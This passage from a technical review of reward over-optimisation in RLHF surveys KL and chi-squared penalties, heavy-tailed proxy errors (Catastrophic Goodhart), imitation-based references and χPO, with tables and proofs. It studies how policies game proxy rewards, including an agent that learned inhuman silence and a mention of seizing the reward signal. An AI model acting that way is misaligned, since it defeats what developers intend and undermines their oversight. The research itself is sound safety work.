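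The theory doesn't explain the downturn. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward under every policy. Extra optimisation would then increase the KL divergence for no gain, but it wouldn't lower the true reward. When the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy is overestimating the reward of the outputs the policy is moving towards. Mroueh derives a drop in the true reward by assuming that this overestimate grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

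### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso study what happens when a proxy can enormously overestimate the true reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proxy is the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of the error exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

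The policy that exploited a 1/t³ tail was one case of their construction. In general, raise the share of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to g/t, and leave all relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Those outputs earn at least t each, so they add at least g to the average, however large t is. If the reference exceeds t with probability p, the KL divergence is at most

(g/t) · log(1/p)

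For a heavy tail, we can choose thresholds at which log(1/p) is arbitrarily small relative to t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. It does not shrink for an exponential tail, because log(1/p) grows in proportion to t. The table uses g = 10, so every policy in it gains at least about 10 units of proxy reward.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL if the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (nats) | KL if it does so with probability e^(−t) (nats) |
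|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true reward has light tails, its expected value can hardly change at these tiny divergences. The policy scores very high on the proxy but is no better than the reference on the true reward. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the expected true reward doesn't collapse.

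Using a different penalty doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for an optimiser that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed and that the true reward has no upper bound. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

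The team tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed by examining two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling can't reach the far tail, the team also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that wrote the best string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.026 units of reward.

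That is reassuring about these two models. A light-tailed proxy suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the team warns that future sources of reward could behave differently. For instance, profit and click counts have no built-in maximum. Clipping the reward rules out the construction, and a developer has to clip it anyway for the R/β limits to apply.

Training also doesn't have to find these policies, which are one high-scoring family among many. But the team thinks failure is likely when a developer holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler's team did. Once the policy exploits errors some of the time, it can raise its score without increasing KL by exploiting more severe errors and letting the quality of its other answers decline.

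### References that imitate people

A flawless reward model would not settle the matter if the reference were the wrong thing to stay close to. Developers trust the reference because it learned from people. But KL has no triangle inequality, so a policy close to the reference can still be far from those people. The exact relation is

KL(π ‖ person) = KL(π ‖ ρ) + E_π[ log( ρ/person ) ]

The penalty controls the first term on the right. The second term is large if π favours outputs to which the reference model ρ gives far more probability than the person does. Imitation training does little to correct this excess probability, because it minimises KL(person ‖ ρ), which averages over what people write.

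Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator must have this fault. Their imitator is a Bayesian one that considers every computable model of the person and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of its program in bits. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Now take any event that has never happened before:

1. For every program in the mixture, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and then switches to a policy with near-maximal reward.
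2. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These extra bits specify the reward, the event and a search for a good policy.
3. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Past data can't lower that ratio, because the two have made the same predictions so far.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability. Switching to that policy costs at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

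If Δ were 200 bits, the agent would need a KL divergence of 139 nats in total over its remaining lifetime, or 0.00014 nats per token over a million tokens. This total doesn't depend on how the person behaves, so choosing a person who would never seek reward this way offers no protection. More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

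The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. The theorem also assumes an imitator that nobody could run, and it shows that a bad policy with a small KL divergence from that imitator exists but not that training would find it. The closest thing to a practical test is the Mixtral experiment, in which the agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent.

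When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts from that experiment, it preferred the agent with a 20-nat budget to the base model 11.3% of the time, and the 10-nat agent 15.3% of the time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from. The experiment shows that a base model can give a simple, inhuman habit enough probability for an agent with a modest budget to exploit it. It doesn't confirm the whole argument, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

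They keep KL as the measure and change the reference. A limit on total variation would be worse, because it would raise the probability only of actions with the highest attainable reward, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the person. The new reference is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model puts 90% on answering and 10% on refusing, and another puts 60% and 40%, the imitator answers with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10%, and asks a human for help the remaining 30% of the time.

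If the set includes the true model of the person, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. The second term is then never positive, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. A sufficiently inclusive set makes this hold with any desired probability below 1.

This approach has considerable drawbacks. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse a handful of neural networks as a substitute where catastrophe is possible. Somebody also has to answer the requests for help. These become rarer, because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, but that would still allow a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. An agent tied to human behaviour also can't do some of what a more capable system could.

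### What chi-squared divergence can guarantee

Another response keeps the reference and penalizes chi-squared divergence instead of KL:

χ² = E_π[ π/ρ ] − 1

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that has some positive correlation c with the true reward under the reference policy. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference's. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

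true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ) / c

For the proof, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and let D be the proxy minus c times the true reward. D has mean 0 and variance 1 − c². Its average under π is therefore

Σ ρ(y) · D(y) · ( π(y)/ρ(y) − 1 )

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of D's variance times χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

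The argument here requires only finite variances, not light tails. In the heavy-tailed construction with probability 1/t³, KL falls from 1.06 nats to 0.0003 as the threshold rises, but χ² grows from 10,000 to 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would stop the policy immediately.

The guarantee is overly conservative when the errors are harmless. Suppose the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and tilting raises the proxy. Because D is Gaussian here, the last column applies the square-root law to it instead of Cauchy–Schwarz. All gains are in standard deviations.

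| KL (nats) | Proxy gain | χ² | True gain guaranteed by χ² | True gain guaranteed by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | −1.3 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 8,102 | −40 | 1.88 |

The chi-squared guarantee ends at about 1.4 nats, and even a correlation of 0.99 would extend it only to 2.8. The KL guarantee keeps growing, but it would be useless if the errors were heavy-tailed. A developer must either assume more about the errors or accept much less movement away from the reference model.

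Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be impossible to use. For every correlation below 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. Their recommended penalty weight is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation, and estimating c requires some measurements of the true reward. Later work has still built on the framework, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

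They tested the penalties in simulated control problems and on a chatbot, for which a larger reward model supplied the true reward. An action penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, while an occupancy penalty compares how often they visit each combination of situation and action. The two penalties are the same for a single chatbot answer. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

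| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

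Every type of penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In insulin dosing, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy made a big improvement, while the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference's, but its patient's glucose drifts far from the healthy range. On the chatbot, chi-squared's lead over KL was 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The comparison also uses the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. Chi-squared worked over a wider range of weights, so the exact choice mattered less.

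### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Huang and colleagues reach chi-squared from a different problem, in which the learner has a fixed set of n comparisons between answers sampled from the reference. A reward model fitted to these data is accurate on average under the reference. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step, its average error under another policy grows at most with the square root of that policy's coverage, C = E_π[π/ρ], so a penalty on coverage is also a penalty on uncertainty about the reward.

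Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/ρ) with π/ρ + log(π/ρ). With a well-chosen β, its true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

Here C is the coverage of the comparison policy, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and V bounds the range of the rewards those policies imply. DPO's guarantees, by contrast, need good coverage of all N policies.

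A four-answer example shows the mechanism. Answer A has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Answers B and C each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). One of them earns 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. Answer D earns 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither B nor C appears in the data, and the learner may then wrongly conclude that the one earning 0 earns 1. In that case, at β = 0.032, the tilted policy puts 99.99% of its probability on that answer, while the χPO optimum puts 0.8% on it and almost all the rest on A.

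In this small example, raising β to about 0.14 gives the tilted policy a true reward of 0.47, close to the 0.5 that A offers. Showing that DPO can fail at every β takes the more elaborate construction in the paper.

The factor e^(2R) is 22,026 at R = 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. Huang's team attributes this factor to the standard model of how people choose between two answers, so it isn't specific to χPO. The best β depends on quantities that the learner can't observe. The guarantee is also useful only against policies that the reference covers well. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a coverage of 1,000, so matching it takes 1,000 times as many comparisons as matching the reference itself. Yet the KL divergence between that policy and the reference is only 6.9 nats. Alignment training often aims to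 make a rare good behaviour common in this way.

The case against KL is also less general than it appears. Wu and colleagues cite an offline result for KL regularization that requires coverage of only one policy. They also analyse online training, in which the learner keeps collecting comparisons on answers from its current policies. There, the shortfall after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T for both KL and the chi-squared mixture, with different constants. These results assume that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward, and Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall on the regularized objective instead of the true reward alone. But new comparisons address the cause of over-optimisation directly, because they correct the reward model on the outputs the policy has begun to favour.
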